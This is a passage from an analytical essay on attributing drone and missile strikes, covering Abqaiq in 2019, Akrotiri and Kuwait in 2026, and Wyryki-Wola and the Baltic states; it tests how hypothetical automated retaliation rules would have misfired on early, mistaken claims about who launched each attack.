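On Sunday, Iraq's prime minister, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, denied reports by the Wall Street Journal and CNN Arabic that the drones had come from Iraqi territory, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. An Iraqi intelligence official, however, blamed Iranian drones flown from militia bases in southern Iraq, according to Middle East Eye's *Baghdad says US does not believe its territory was used*. On Monday, Abdul-Mahdi's office announced that Pompeo had told him by phone that American information supported the denial. Some US officials were still examining whether the missiles had come from Iraq or Iran, according to AFP's *Iraq PM, US secretary of state discuss drone attacks on Saudi plants* (2019).

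President Trump tweeted on Sunday that there was reason to believe the United States knew the culprit, and that it was "locked and loaded depending on verification" (reproduced in TWZ's *Everything You Need To Know About The Attacks On Saudi Arabia's Oil*, 2019). He was waiting to hear whom Saudi Arabia blamed. Trump was describing something close to an agreement rule run by people, in which the weapons were ready but the order depended on a second party's judgement.

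Saudi officials never quite gave him that judgement. On Monday their military spokesman, Colonel Turki al-Malki, said that the weapons were Iranian and had not come from Yemen. On Tuesday the energy minister said, "We don't fully know what happened." On Wednesday al-Malki called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran", but said his government was still "working to know exactly the launch point". The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, collects these statements.

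### How far the weapons could fly

At Wednesday's briefing al-Malki displayed wreckage and said that eighteen drones had attacked Abqaiq, four cruise missiles had hit Khurais, and three more missiles had crashed in the desert. The UN Panel, which inspected the sites and the debris at Saudi Arabia's invitation, treated this total of 25 as a minimum because a few obvious targets had escaped damage and other weapons might have failed on the way.

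To test the Houthi claim, the Panel estimated each weapon's range by dividing its fuel capacity by the rate at which the engine burns fuel, then multiplying by its speed.

| Weapon and fuel | Flying time | Speed | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with the 25-litre tank found in the wreckage | about 3 hours | 180–210 km/h | 540–630 km |
| The same drone with a second, 10-litre tank | about 4¼ hours | 180–210 km/h | 760–900 km |
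| Cruise missile with 212 litres | about 68 minutes | 735 km/h | about 800 km |

Houthi-held territory was about 1,200 kilometres from Abqaiq and 1,000 from Khurais, so even the most generous estimate fell short.

The Panel admits that its range estimates are rough. It based the missile's range on fuel consumption at full thrust, and the missile might have flown further at lower thrust, although several governments gave the Panel a lower estimate of about 700 kilometres. The drone's range depends heavily on the size of its fuel tank. One government told the Panel that the drone carried 60 litres, which by the same formula would give it a range of roughly 1,300 to 1,500 kilometres, enough to reach Abqaiq from Houthi territory. The Panel rejected the 60-litre figure because it did not believe tanks of that size would fit in the fuselage.

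The weapons' range is also stronger evidence against a launch from Houthi territory than against a launch from anywhere in Yemen. Yemen's north-eastern corner, where the Houthis had little or no control, is only about 850 kilometres from Abqaiq. In the first days after the attack, TWZ suggested that the Houthis might have moved launchers there.

### Direction and debris

The damage at Abqaiq suggested that the weapons came from the north or north-west. At Khurais the weapons came from the north or north-east, and a surveillance camera filmed one of the missiles arriving. Weapons launched from Yemen could have reached the sites from those directions only by looping around, and they apparently lacked the fuel for even the direct route.

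In December 2019 an unnamed government told the Panel that one drone's flight computer held a waypoint about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq. The Panel could not verify this. An American interim report that month, described in The Algemeiner's *US Probe of Saudi Oil Attack Shows It Came From North*, reported that a drone had passed through a location the same distance and direction from Abqaiq. The two reports probably rely on the same recovered computer, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence.

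The debris linked the weapons to Iran but did not show where they were launched. American analysts found a circuit board with what looked like a Persian-calendar date, a wiring label from a company they associated with Iran, and engines "nearly identical" to those on Iranian drones. Yet they acknowledged in the same interim report that nothing in the wreckage "definitively reveals an attack origin". UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that month that the UN was "unable to independently corroborate" that the weapons were Iranian, according to The Business Standard's *UN unable to verify that weapons used in Saudi oil attack*. The Panel had repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia for access to the flight recorders and guidance systems, the parts most likely to contain the route, but had not been able to inspect them.

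### Why no launch track exists in public

US officials told the Wall Street Journal that American and Saudi forces failed to detect the launch (*U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities*). The weapons flew low, and both militaries had been watching mainly Saudi Arabia's southern border with Yemen. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, admitted that US ships and aircraft nearby had not tracked the weapons either. According to the news digest Daily Alert, he said the United States had no "unblinking eye" on the whole region.

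Saudi Arabia had short-range guns and missiles around Abqaiq, which could at best have detected the last part of the flight. After the attack, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called for American forces, which had the same gaps, to get elevated sensors and air-defence systems that cover every direction. Low-flying drones evaded radar again at Akrotiri and in Kuwait in 2026.

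However, TWZ's *Here's All The New Info You Need To Know In The Aftermath* (2019) mentions reports that the United States did have radar tracks supporting its conclusion about the launch point. A sensor might have caught part of the flight, or analysts might have found a faint track in recordings afterwards, but neither would have helped an automated system that had to respond on Saturday morning.

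### Two wordings in one UN document

*UN investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (Nichols, 2020) quoted the Panel's report in January 2020, before its release. According to the leaked text, the Houthi forces "did not launch the attacks". The summary of the published version is less definite, describing them as "unlikely to be responsible".

The published document contains both wordings, which shows that diplomats had not softened the text. The summary uses "unlikely", and the final paragraph of the annex on the attack uses "did not launch". In the body of the report, the Panel only "doubts" that the weapons had enough range.

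The annex better supports a finding that the Houthis were unlikely to have launched the attack than the Panel's flat conclusion that they did not. Just before that conclusion, the Panel concedes that the Houthis could in theory have launched from inside Saudi Arabia, another country, a ship or an aircraft. It calls this "highly unlikely" because the operation was so complex and the Houthis lacked suitable platforms. Those are sound reasons to doubt the Houthis' claim of responsibility, but they leave some room for error.

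The Panel did not name a launch country or an attacker, and identifying the attacker was not part of its job. The United States nevertheless argued that the report supported the view that Iran was responsible, according to Crisis Group. The report is consistent with that view and rejects the main alternative, but it never states that Iran was responsible.

### The reported decision in Tehran

The most specific account of who ordered the attack is a November 2019 Reuters investigation, which appears in Gulf News as *Inside Iran's plot to attack Saudi Arabia*. Three officials familiar with the planning and a fourth close to Iran's decision-making described at least five meetings of Iranian security officials and said that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had approved the attack on condition that it hit no civilians or Americans.

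A Middle Eastern source named Ahvaz air base, in south-western Iran, as the launch site. Three US officials and two other people gave matching accounts, although all of them may have relied on the same intelligence. Some of the weapons reportedly flew over Iraq and Kuwait so that Iran could deny involvement. If so, the detour was meant to defeat the reasoning that a launch-point rule depends on.

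Ahvaz is about 650 kilometres from Abqaiq. Even without a detour, that is slightly farther than the Panel estimated a drone could fly with the one fuel tank the Panel had found, so a drone launched from Ahvaz would probably have needed the second tank. The American range estimate of 900 kilometres is enough for the flight.

Iran has always denied taking part. The spokesman for its UN mission answered "No, no, no, no, no, and no" when asked about the meetings and Khamenei's role.

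### How the early statements held up

| Early statement | Launch place | Responsible actor |
|---|---|---|
| Houthi spokesman, 14 September | Implied Yemen; the range estimates contradict this | The Houthis; the UN Panel rejected the claim |
| Pompeo, 14 September | Not Yemen; well supported | Iran; largely supported, but the UN never confirmed it |
| Iraqi intelligence official, 15 September | Southern Iraq; US officials denied it, and no public evidence settles it | Iranian drones flown from militia bases; no public evidence of a militia role |
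| Saudi spokesman, 16–18 September | Somewhere to the north; still accurate | "Sponsored by Iran", with no attacker named; consistent with later evidence |

The intent behind the attack is easier to establish than its origin. Four missiles hit four towers at Khurais, each in the same spot, and nobody has suggested that this was an accident.

Pompeo's accusation held up better than one of his reasons for it. On 18 September he told reporters that the United States had "never seen" these cruise missiles in Houthi hands, according to The Iran Primer's *Pompeo in the Gulf* (2019). The Panel identified them as the Quds-1, which the Houthis had already shown in public. The Panel had also found the same type in the wreckage of strikes on a Saudi airport in June and August and on a desalination plant in June. Pompeo also became more cautious about the launch site, and by 22 September he was citing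 an intelligence judgement that a launch from Iran was "likely", according to Iran Watch's *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo with Margaret Brennan of CBS Face the Nation* (2019).

### What a false claim would have done to an automated rule

Suppose Saudi Arabia had been using an automated system like the one imagined for Poland, and the system had received public statements as they appeared. The Houthi claim of responsibility came first, so the report trigger would have set off a strike on Houthi-held Yemen that Saturday.

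Saudi Arabia was already bombing the Houthis, so one more raid might have changed little in that war. It would still have punished a group that probably hadn't fired and left the likely attacker alone. Later that September the Houthis publicly offered a ceasefire, and the Panel found that both sides had broadly kept to it. A heavy automatic strike might have prevented that ceasefire, which no one could have foreseen on the day of the attack.

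If the programmer had accepted statements from governments but not armed groups, the same rule would have struck Iran because of Pompeo's tweet. If the programmer had accepted only Saudi officials' statements, he would have had to decide whether to treat "sponsored by Iran" as "launched by Iran". Pompeo thought the difference was irrelevant, and argued that Iran could not escape responsibility by subcontracting such an attack. His position is defensible, but someone would have had to write it into the program before knowing how much Iran had done.

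Claims of responsibility are a poor input because they can be made with almost no effort or risk, and a machine that acts on them lets the claimant choose its target. Claiming the attack added little to the danger the Houthis already faced from Saudi Arabia, and Iran had a great deal to gain if people believed the claim.

A designer could add checks, but they would have given mixed results here:

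- **Has the group told the truth before?** The Houthis would probably have passed. Four weeks earlier they had claimed a ten-drone attack on the Shaybah oil field, more than 1,000 kilometres from their territory, and the Panel matched wreckage from it to a drone they had displayed.
- **Does the claim fit the damage?** They said ten drones, but within two days US officials were counting 17 to 19 points of impact. This would have raised doubts without settling the matter, since the Houthis might have fired missiles as well and mentioned only the drones.
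- **Could the weapons have flown that far?** This gives the best answer, but the Panel needed measurements of fuel tanks from the wreckage to reach it.

Ignoring every claim of responsibility would not solve the problem either, because it would have meant rejecting true claims along with this one. The Panel was confident that the Houthis had carried out a number of other attacks on Saudi Arabia that year.

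### Yemen, Iran or Iraq: the other triggers

The weapon-type trigger's result would have depended on how its database classified missiles. Images of what looked like a Quds-1 in the desert were circulating by 16 September. A rule that matched wreckage to known arsenals would have attributed the strike to the Houthis, who had been using that missile since June. A rule that matched designs might have attributed it to Iran, because Saudi Arabia described the missile as a variant of the Iranian Ya Ali. An accurate record of the Houthi arsenal could therefore have led the system to strike the wrong party, and a record containing Pompeo's mistake would have made it more likely to strike the right one. The drones would have pointed towards Iran, since the Houthis had never displayed that model.

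The launch-point trigger would not have fired, because it would have had no track. A designer unwilling to wait for a track might have let it estimate the origin from the direction of approach. Treated as exact bearings, the Panel's directions (north-north-west from Abqaiq and north-north-east from Khurais) cross about 100 kilometres north of Abqaiq, inside Saudi Arabia. A simple program would output that point as the launch site, although its location strongly suggests that at least some of the weapons had turned on the way.

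Another possible flight path, shown on a Saudi briefing slide, ran through the crash sites of the three missiles that fell short and back to southern Iraq. An automated system that relied on this path would have bombed a country that was hosting American troops and whose government denied any part in the attack. The press reports about militia bases would have seemed to confirm the choice of target.

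The agreement trigger would not have fired at its 24-hour check because no launch point had been established. Waiting longer would hardly have helped, since by the end of 2019 the public evidence indicated a launch to the north and weapons with Iranian features, but not which country the weapons were launched from. If the rule required a launch country, it would never have triggered retaliation for the largest attack on oil facilities in the region since 1991. A planner who knew this could avoid retaliation by sending the weapons low and on an indirect route, which is what the Reuters sources say Iran did.

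### What the two governments did

Saudi Arabia invited the UN and other countries to send investigators. Its minister of state for foreign affairs signalled that the kingdom would wait for their results before announcing a response. Its ambassador in London told the BBC that they were "trying not to react too quickly", because more conflict was the last thing the region needed.

Trump said on 16 September that he thought a strike on Iran would be proportionate but that he was in no rush. Four days later his administration imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank. US officials told Reuters that the United States had also carried out cyber attacks against Iran. On 26 September the Pentagon announced that it was sending Saudi Arabia a Patriot missile battery, four Sentinel radars and 200 personnel, according to Dahlgren's *US Deploying Air and Missile Defenses to Saudi Arabia*. The radars can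 detect drones and cruise missiles out to 75 kilometres. In October the Pentagon announced fighter aircraft, more missile defences and 2,800 more troops. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia announced a military strike on Iran.

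## Akrotiri, March 2026, and Kuwait, November 2026: Iranian-type drones with disputed launchers

Iran designed the Shahed, a cheap drone that flies into its target and explodes. Several armed groups allied with Iran also have Iranian drones, so recognising the weapon does not show whether Iran's own forces or a militia in another country launched it. That question arose after two strikes in 2026. A drone hit a British airbase in Cyprus two days into the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, and a second strike killed two Italian technicians in Kuwait in November.

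### Midnight at Akrotiri

The first drone struck RAF Akrotiri, on the southern tip of Cyprus, a few minutes after midnight on Monday 2 March. Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* (2026) puts the impact at about 10:03 pm on 1 March, while the British Ministry of Defence put it at "midnight on 2 March", according to Arab Times' *UK Says Shahed-type Drone That Hit RAF Akrotiri Was Not Launched* (2026). The two times agree if the first is London time, because Cyprus is two hours ahead of London in winter.

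Accounts of what the drone hit became more specific. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) says the base's administration at first reported only a suspected drone impact at the airbase. Later on 2 March, the drone was thought to have hit a hangar. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* (2026) identified the hangar as one used by American U-2 spy planes. Nobody was hurt, and the ministry reported no damage to equipment inside.

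John Healey, the British defence secretary, gave the first assessment. In a post on 2 March, between 2 and 26 hours after the impact, he called the strike an example of "attacks by Iran & its proxies across the region". The Cypriot newspaper Politis (2026) reproduced the post alongside his ministry's statement that it was still urgently investigating the drone's origin. Healey's wording has remained accurate, largely because it covers almost every plausible suspect. Many people nevertheless assumed that the drone had come from Iran.

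On 4 March, more than two days after the strike, the ministry announced that the drone "was not launched from Iran". It did not name a launch site or an attacker.

### Ruling out Iran without a track

According to Middle East Eye, an unnamed official told The Sun that British intelligence had ruled out Iran "based on type of drone and its range and ability". Akrotiri is about 245 kilometres from Beirut, 550 from the western edge of Iraq and 1,100 from the nearest part of Iran, so a short-range drone could have come from Lebanon or Iraq but not from Iran.

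The ministry did not publish the drone's exact model or range, so the argument is hard to check. Many estimates of the range of the Shahed-136, the best-known version, are well above 1,100 kilometres. British analysts may have identified a smaller model in the wreckage or had other evidence they did not disclose.

Officials reportedly believed the drone had evaded detection by flying low and slow, even though Britain had sent extra radar to the base in the preceding weeks. By the earlier formula, a radar with its antenna at 30 metres can first detect a drone flying 50 metres above the sea at a distance of about 52 kilometres. Nobody has published this drone's altitude, but a drone flying from Beirut at 50 metres would have completed almost four-fifths of its flight before the radar could detect it, and would then have been about 17 minutes from the base.

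Even a good track of those last minutes might not have revealed the launch site. A line from Akrotiri 12 degrees south of east crosses the Lebanese coast just north of Beirut, then passes over Syria and Iraq into south-western Iran. Even if a drone arriving along that line had flown straight, it could have been launched from any of the four countries.

Not knowing the launch point also makes the motive harder to judge. Healey's best assessment was that the drone took off before Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced on Sunday evening that the United States could use British bases against Iranian missile sites. If so, the strike was not a response to the announcement. But estimating the launch time requires knowing how far the drone flew. At 180 kilometres an hour, the flight would have taken about 80 minutes from Beirut and three hours from western Iraq.

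### Lebanon, Hezbollah and the Revolutionary Guard

An unnamed Cypriot official said on 5 March that the drone had taken off from Beirut. Cyprus's foreign minister also named Lebanon. British officials believed that a pro-Iran militia in Lebanon or western Iraq had launched it, but their investigation had not conclusively established the launch site.

Nobody claimed responsibility. Over the following days, senior Cypriot officials increasingly blamed Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon. On 8 March Lebanon's foreign minister, Youssef Raggi, blamed it too. He had an interest in doing so, because he feared that Cyprus might "confuse the Lebanese state with those acting outside its authority". His government had outlawed Hezbollah's military activities on 2 March, the day of the strike. Hezbollah's former leader had threatened Cyprus in 2024, which makes the accusation more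 plausible but does not prove it.

Long War Journal, which belongs to a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, considers a launch from Lebanon almost certain but thinks Iran's Revolutionary Guard might still have been responsible. On 6 March Israel announced that it had bombed a headquarters of the Guard's Aerospace Force, which develops and operates the Shahed, in Beirut's southern suburbs. This is weak evidence that the Guard was responsible, because it comes from a party to the war and concerns an office in Beirut, not the launch.

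If the drone did come from Lebanon, Hezbollah may have fired it on its own initiative or on Iranian orders, or Guard personnel may have fired it themselves. Iran would be responsible in the last two cases, even though the drone was launched from Lebanon. Even then, Tehran's leaders might not have chosen this target, because Iranian forces were working from orders given in advance.

### Kuwait, 26 November

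At about 2 pm on 26 November 2026, drones attacked Kuwaiti military installations, including an air-defence radar station. Two technicians from the Italian unit of the German arms company Rheinmetall were maintaining antennas there. The attack killed both and injured a Kuwaiti captain and a Pakistani national.

Kuwait quickly blamed Iran. il Giornale's *Droni iraniani sul Kuwait, uccisi due civili italiani* (2026) reported the accusation at 14:21 Italian time, or 16:21 in Kuwait. If the reported time of the attack is in Kuwaiti time, Kuwait made this first assessment within two hours and 21 minutes of the attack.

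Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, told the Senate the same day that "several Iranian-made drones" had attacked, according to *Two Italians killed in Iranian drone strike in Kuwait*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Reuters' *Two Italians killed in Iranian drone attack in Kuwait, Italy says* (2026) called them "Iranian drones" in its summary of the speech. Readers could easily take that phrase to mean that Iran launched the drones, just as many took "Russian-made" to mean that Russia was the attacker after Przewodów. But Tajani did hold Iran responsible that day, and he announced that Italy would complain to the Iranian embassy.

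A spokesman for Iran's armed forces said they had carried out no offensive operations in the region, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi offered a joint investigation with Kuwait, according to Khaleej Times' *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). Iranian media suggested that Ukraine might have staged the attack to widen the war. Tehran Times' *Italians pay price in US proxy game with Ukrainian pawns* argued that American arms makers gained when European ones looked unsafe. The Iranian side produced nothing stronger than these possible motives, which are not evidence of who carried out the attack.

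Within two days, Tajani was distinguishing between where the drone was made and who had launched it. Il Giornale's *Kuwait, Tajani accusa l’Iran. La procura apre un’inchiesta* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti checks indicated the drone had been built in Iran, but nobody had yet established whether it came directly from Iran or from an allied militia. Tajani pointed out that Iran's allies, such as the Houthis and pro-Iranian factions in Iraq, also have such drones, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Due tecnici italiani uccisi in Kuwait mentre lavoravano sui radar Skyguard*.

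Iran's recent conduct makes it a strong suspect. Earlier that month it had claimed strikes on American drone and missile sites in Kuwait. It had also denied a 3 June drone strike on Kuwait's airport that killed one person and injured 63. Italpress' *Kuwait, l'analista Al Mutairi "Basta Iran, serve la verità"* mentions Kuwaiti footage of the drone hitting the terminal. The footage confirms that there was a drone, but it cannot show who launched it. Badour Al Mutairi, the Kuwaiti analyst interviewed there, accepts that Iran's earlier claims do not prove it carried out the November attack.

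An Iraqi militia is also a plausible launcher. Riccardo Alcaro, a researcher at an institute in Rome, suggested that such a group might have wanted to weaken Kuwait's defences before renewed fighting with the United States, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. He offered this only as a hypothesis.

Radar tracks could help show whether the drones were launched from Iran or Iraq, but neither Kuwait nor Italy has published any. Kuwait's military said only that it had detected and dealt with several drones in Kuwaiti airspace. Iran and Iraq both lie within about 90 kilometres of Kuwait City, and only a river separates them at the head of the Gulf, so a small tracking error or a single turn by a drone could make a launch from one country appear to come from the other.

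Radar may have been no use in an earlier attack on Kuwait. On 1 March a drone killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba. An internal US inquiry concluded that no sensor had detected the drone, according to a Washington Post source quoted in il Giornale's *Nessun sensore lo ha rilevato* (2026). It may have been a jet-powered Shahed, which the site's defences were not set up to counter.

The attackers' intent in November is also uncertain. Tajani described a strike on the radar station, but Kuwait's ministry said falling debris had caused the injuries. If the drones were heading elsewhere when Kuwaiti forces shot them down, the attackers may not have been aiming at the place where the two men died.

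The case remains open in the latest reports. Araghchi told Tajani that Iran's forces had not launched the drone and that it had not come from Iran, according to Adnkronos' *Tecnici italiani uccisi in Kuwait, oggi le salme a Ciampino* of 2 December. Tajani said there would be investigations, "e si vedrà" ("and we shall see"). Prosecutors in Rome had by then opened a homicide inquiry.

### What the weapon-type trigger would have got wrong

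In the replays below, Akrotiri and Kuwait each have a hypothetical automated system like the one imagined for Saudi Arabia, with missiles that can reach every suspect.

If the weapon-type trigger were based on the drone's design, it would have set off retaliation against Iran in both cases. Nobody has publicly established the facts needed to determine whether that would have been a mistake.

| Who launched the drone | Was Iran the launch place? | Was Iran a responsible actor? | Still possible for |
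|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian forces in Iran | Yes | Yes | Kuwait |
| Iranian forces in another country | No | Yes | Both |
| A militia abroad, on Iran's orders | No | Yes, together with the militia | Both |
| A militia abroad, acting alone | No | No | Both |

The table follows the British finding in excluding the possibility that the Akrotiri attack was launched from Iran. It also omits Iran's claim that Ukraine staged the Kuwait attack. If that claim were true, a strike on Iran would hit the wrong launch location and the wrong attacker.

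A strike on Iran could therefore punish the right party and still leave the launch crew untouched. This mattered at Akrotiri because two more drones approached around midday on Monday. British fighters shot them down while the origin of the first drone was still unknown. Bombing Iran would not have stopped a crew in Beirut that already had its drones and orders.

A system that matched the drone to everyone known to have that type would not automatically choose Iran, but it would produce a long list of possible launchers. The list would include Iran, Hezbollah, Iraqi militias and Russia, which makes its own version of the Shahed. A designer could program the system to hold fire whenever it found several possible launchers. That would prevent a wrong strike here, but any state could then protect itself from retaliation by giving the type of drone it uses to enough allies.

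### The other three triggers

The report trigger's response at Akrotiri would have depended on how it read the ampersand in Healey's statement. A program that targeted the only state he named would have struck Iran on 2 March, two days before his ministry ruled out a launch from there. Britain had just agreed to let American forces make only "specific, limited defensive" strikes from its bases, so an automated strike would have taken the country much further into the war than its government had chosen to go. A stricter program that waited for a named official to identify one attacker might have struck Hezbollah several days later.

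In the Kuwait case, the same trigger would have launched a strike on Iran by 16:21, because Kuwait's first statement named Iran without qualification. Waiting for a second government to agree would have added little, since Italy soon did and its information about the drone came from Kuwait.

The launch-point trigger would not have fired after either strike if the public record is complete and no sensor had a usable track. If the programmer had also let the machine use officials' statements about the launch site, it would have struck Lebanon on 5 March. If the Cypriot official was right about Beirut, it would have hit a country whose government had just banned the likely attacker's military activities.

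The agreement trigger would also have held fire at its 24-hour check, because it had no launch point to compare. At Akrotiri, it might have fired after a longer wait. By 5 March a machine could have combined the Cypriot statement about Beirut with Hezbollah's known arsenal and struck Hezbollah in Lebanon. Hezbollah is probably a better answer than Iran, but British investigators were still considering western Iraq as the launch point, and the Guard's possible role was unresolved.

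Britain responded by sending a destroyer and helicopters armed to shoot down drones. Kuwait summoned Iran's ambassador and reserved the right to self-defence, according to La Verità's *Tecnici italiani uccisi in Kuwait, Roma apre un’inchiesta* (2026). Al Mutairi wants an independent inquiry to examine the debris and flight paths and publish its findings. The inquiry might establish where the drone took off, but investigators would probably need intercepted messages or a witness to learn who gave the order.

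## Wyryki-Wola, 2025, and the Baltic drones, 2026: damage first blamed on Russia

It is still unclear whether a drone or debris from an interception killed the two technicians in Kuwait, but Polish investigators did identify what hit a house in Wyryki-Wola, a village in eastern Poland. Something tore through the roof early on 10 September 2025, while Russian drones were crossing the country. Two days later, a Polish diplomat presented the damage to the UN Security Council as caused by Russia. A year later, prosecutors announced that a missile from an allied fighter jet had caused it.

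### The incursion

Russian drones did enter Poland that night. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the military had recorded 19 incursions and that Polish and allied aircraft had shot down three or four drones, according to The Media Line's *In a First, Poland Shoots Down Russian Drones, Cites ‘Reckless’ Airspace Incursion*. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* reports that investigators eventually counted more than 30 drones in 27 places. They were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia uses to overload air defences, and most carried no explosives. Their flight paths led back to mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied territory. Several crossed Belarus on the way.

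Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the drones used that night could fly at most 700 kilometres and so could not have reached Poland, the Kyiv Independent reported. But one drone came down at Mniszków, which is 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border and almost 800 kilometres from the nearest corner of the Bryansk region.

Russia's intent is less certain. Marcin Bosacki, a state secretary at Poland's foreign ministry, told the Security Council that one or two intrusions might be a malfunction, but not 19 in seven hours. His argument is stronger against separate faults than against jamming, which Belarus blamed and which can mislead many drones at once. The American representative said the violation happened "intentionally or otherwise", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US accuses Russia of violating international law after drone attack on Poland* (2025). Rzeczpospolita has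 heard that investigators lean towards a deliberate test of Polish and allied defences, but their conclusion is in the classified part of the file. They closed the case in October 2026 without finding out who had ordered the raid.

### What hit the roof

The owner of the house said a drone had hit it. On 11 September prosecutors in Lublin, the provincial capital, listed the places where objects had fallen and wrote that an "unidentified drone" had struck a home in Wyryki-Wola (Dziennik Wschodni's *Prokuratura bada sprawę dronów znalezionych na Lubelszczyźnie. Co wiadomo na ten moment?*). But their spokeswoman told reporters the same day there was no final confirmation that a drone, or part of one, had fallen on the house (RMF24's *Rosyjskie drony na Lubelszczyźnie*). The interior ministry had announced on 10 September that searchers had found seven drones and the wreckage of "one missile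 of unknown origin".

Bosacki spoke in New York the next day. He said the drones had "tried to target Polish homes" and showed the Council the house in Wyryki as one of those homes. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text of his speech in *Poland participates in the UN Security Council meeting on Russian violations* (2025). The Bulgarian outlet Fakti's *Missile that hit house in Poland was probably fired by Dutch F-35* (2025) says that authorities had called the object a drone from the start, but Bosacki's speech is the clearest official statement on record blaming Russia for this damage. He gave it more than two days after the hit, and by then the prosecutors' spokeswoman had publicly left the matter open.

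On 16 September Rzeczpospolita, citing sources in the security services, reported that the object was an AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile, fired from a Polish F-16, and that its guidance had failed and its warhead had not exploded. The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025) quotes a former military intelligence officer who agreed that there had been no detonation, "as can be seen in the photos". Prosecutors said only that they had not identified the object as a drone or drone fragments (Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house*). Just over a week later the news portal Onet reported that a Dutch F-35 had probably fired the missile.

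The prosecutors announced their finding on the first anniversary, 10 September 2026. An F-35 had fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a smaller missile than the AIM-120, at drones near the village, and the warhead had exploded when it hit the building. TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa* reports that a military police laboratory established that the warhead had exploded, and that command records confirmed that Poland's operational commander had ordered the shot. The blast damaged three families' homes and outbuildings and two cars, but hurt nobody. The prosecutors' spokesman told Rzeczpospolita that the pilot was Dutch.

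The first press account was therefore right that a defender's missile had hit the house, but wrong about the missile's type, the aircraft and the explosion. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* explains some of these errors. Both kinds of jet carry the same missiles, and the Polish military did not know at first which had fired. Whether the missile missed or malfunctioned is still secret. The prosecutors' account is nevertheless credible, because Poland's government had good reason to dislike it. The initial drone explanation persists even in the Rzeczpospolita article, whose photo caption still describes a roof destroyed by a drone.

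### The right culprit and the wrong damage

Suppose Poland had been using the hypothetical system from the Przewodów case, but set to retaliate only if an attack damaged a building. A programmer might add this condition to avoid starting a war over unarmed decoys in fields. The house in Wyryki-Wola, the only damaged building in the prosecutors' first list, would have met it.

The report trigger would have identified Russia on 10 September from Tusk's speech to parliament. It would have fired that day if it accepted news photographs as proof of damage, or after Bosacki's speech if it needed an official to connect the damage to Russia.

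The weapon-type trigger would also have identified Russia, by 11 September at the latest, when prosecutors announced that they had found Gerberas. The missile fragments at the house would have pointed to the United States as the designer, and to Poland and the Netherlands among the users. No programmer would let the machine fire at an ally, so it would presumably exclude allies as suspects. If it did this by ignoring fragments of allied weapons, it would lose the only physical evidence that Russia had not damaged the house.

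The launch-point trigger's result would have depended on how much of each flight its sensors tracked. If radar had picked up the drones only near the Polish border, the system would have attributed them to Ukraine and Belarus, the two countries from which they entered Poland. With the full tracks that investigators used later, it would have located the launchers in Russia. It would also have needed a rule for launchers in occupied Ukraine, because a map of recognised borders would place them in Ukraine.

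If those tracks were available within 24 hours, the agreement trigger, the most cautious of the four rules, would have set off retaliation against Russia. Two independent indicators, the launch area and the Gerbera wreckage, correctly show that Russia sent drones into Poland. But a Dutch pilot acting on Polish orders had done the damage, and neither indicator shows whether a drone hit the house.

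In this way, interception and retaliation can each lead to more of the other. Two more missiles missed their targets that night and hit a farm plot at Choiny and a forest at Krzywowierzba-Kolonia. If either had hit a building, the automated system would have had more damage to attribute to Russia. The more missiles a country fires to defend itself over its own villages, the more of this damage it is likely to cause.

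A designer could require the machine to account for every missile its own side had fired before it blamed the enemy for any damage. This safeguard is sensible, and the Polish authorities knew about both the shots and the missile wreckage on the first day. But it would be slow, because somebody has to find and identify the fragments. In April 2026 military police were still collecting part of a missile, probably fired on the night of the Wyryki-Wola incident, from an orchard in Jarosławiec (TVP Info, 2026). An attacker could exploit the delay by mixing armed drones with decoys, so that the defenders' own fire put all the damage in doubt.

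### Drones that Ukraine launched and Russia's airspace delivered

In March 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, some up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory. Within about 48 hours, drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). The one in Lithuania had flown over Belarus and fell on a frozen lake on the night of 23 March. Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė identified it as Ukrainian.

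Early on 25 March a second drone entered Latvia from Russia and exploded near Krāslava at around 02:30. Latvian radar had detected it about ten or twenty minutes earlier, depending on the account, so it tracked only the end of a flight that must have covered more than 450 kilometres from Ukraine. The defence ministry examined the debris and announced that morning that the drone was Ukrainian, according to Kyiv Independent's *Latvia, Estonia say drones that strayed into their territory overnight were Ukrainian*.

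The third drone crossed from Russia into Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station at 03:43. The station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, one of the ports under attack. Estonian officials initially said that the drone had come from Russian territory and, on the available information, had not been directed at Estonia. They did not say whose it was, but some media called it Russian. El Español's *Drones ucranianos y rusos impactan en Estonia y Letonia en plena batalla* (2026) quoted those officials, yet reported that "un dron ruso" (a Russian drone) had hit the chimney.

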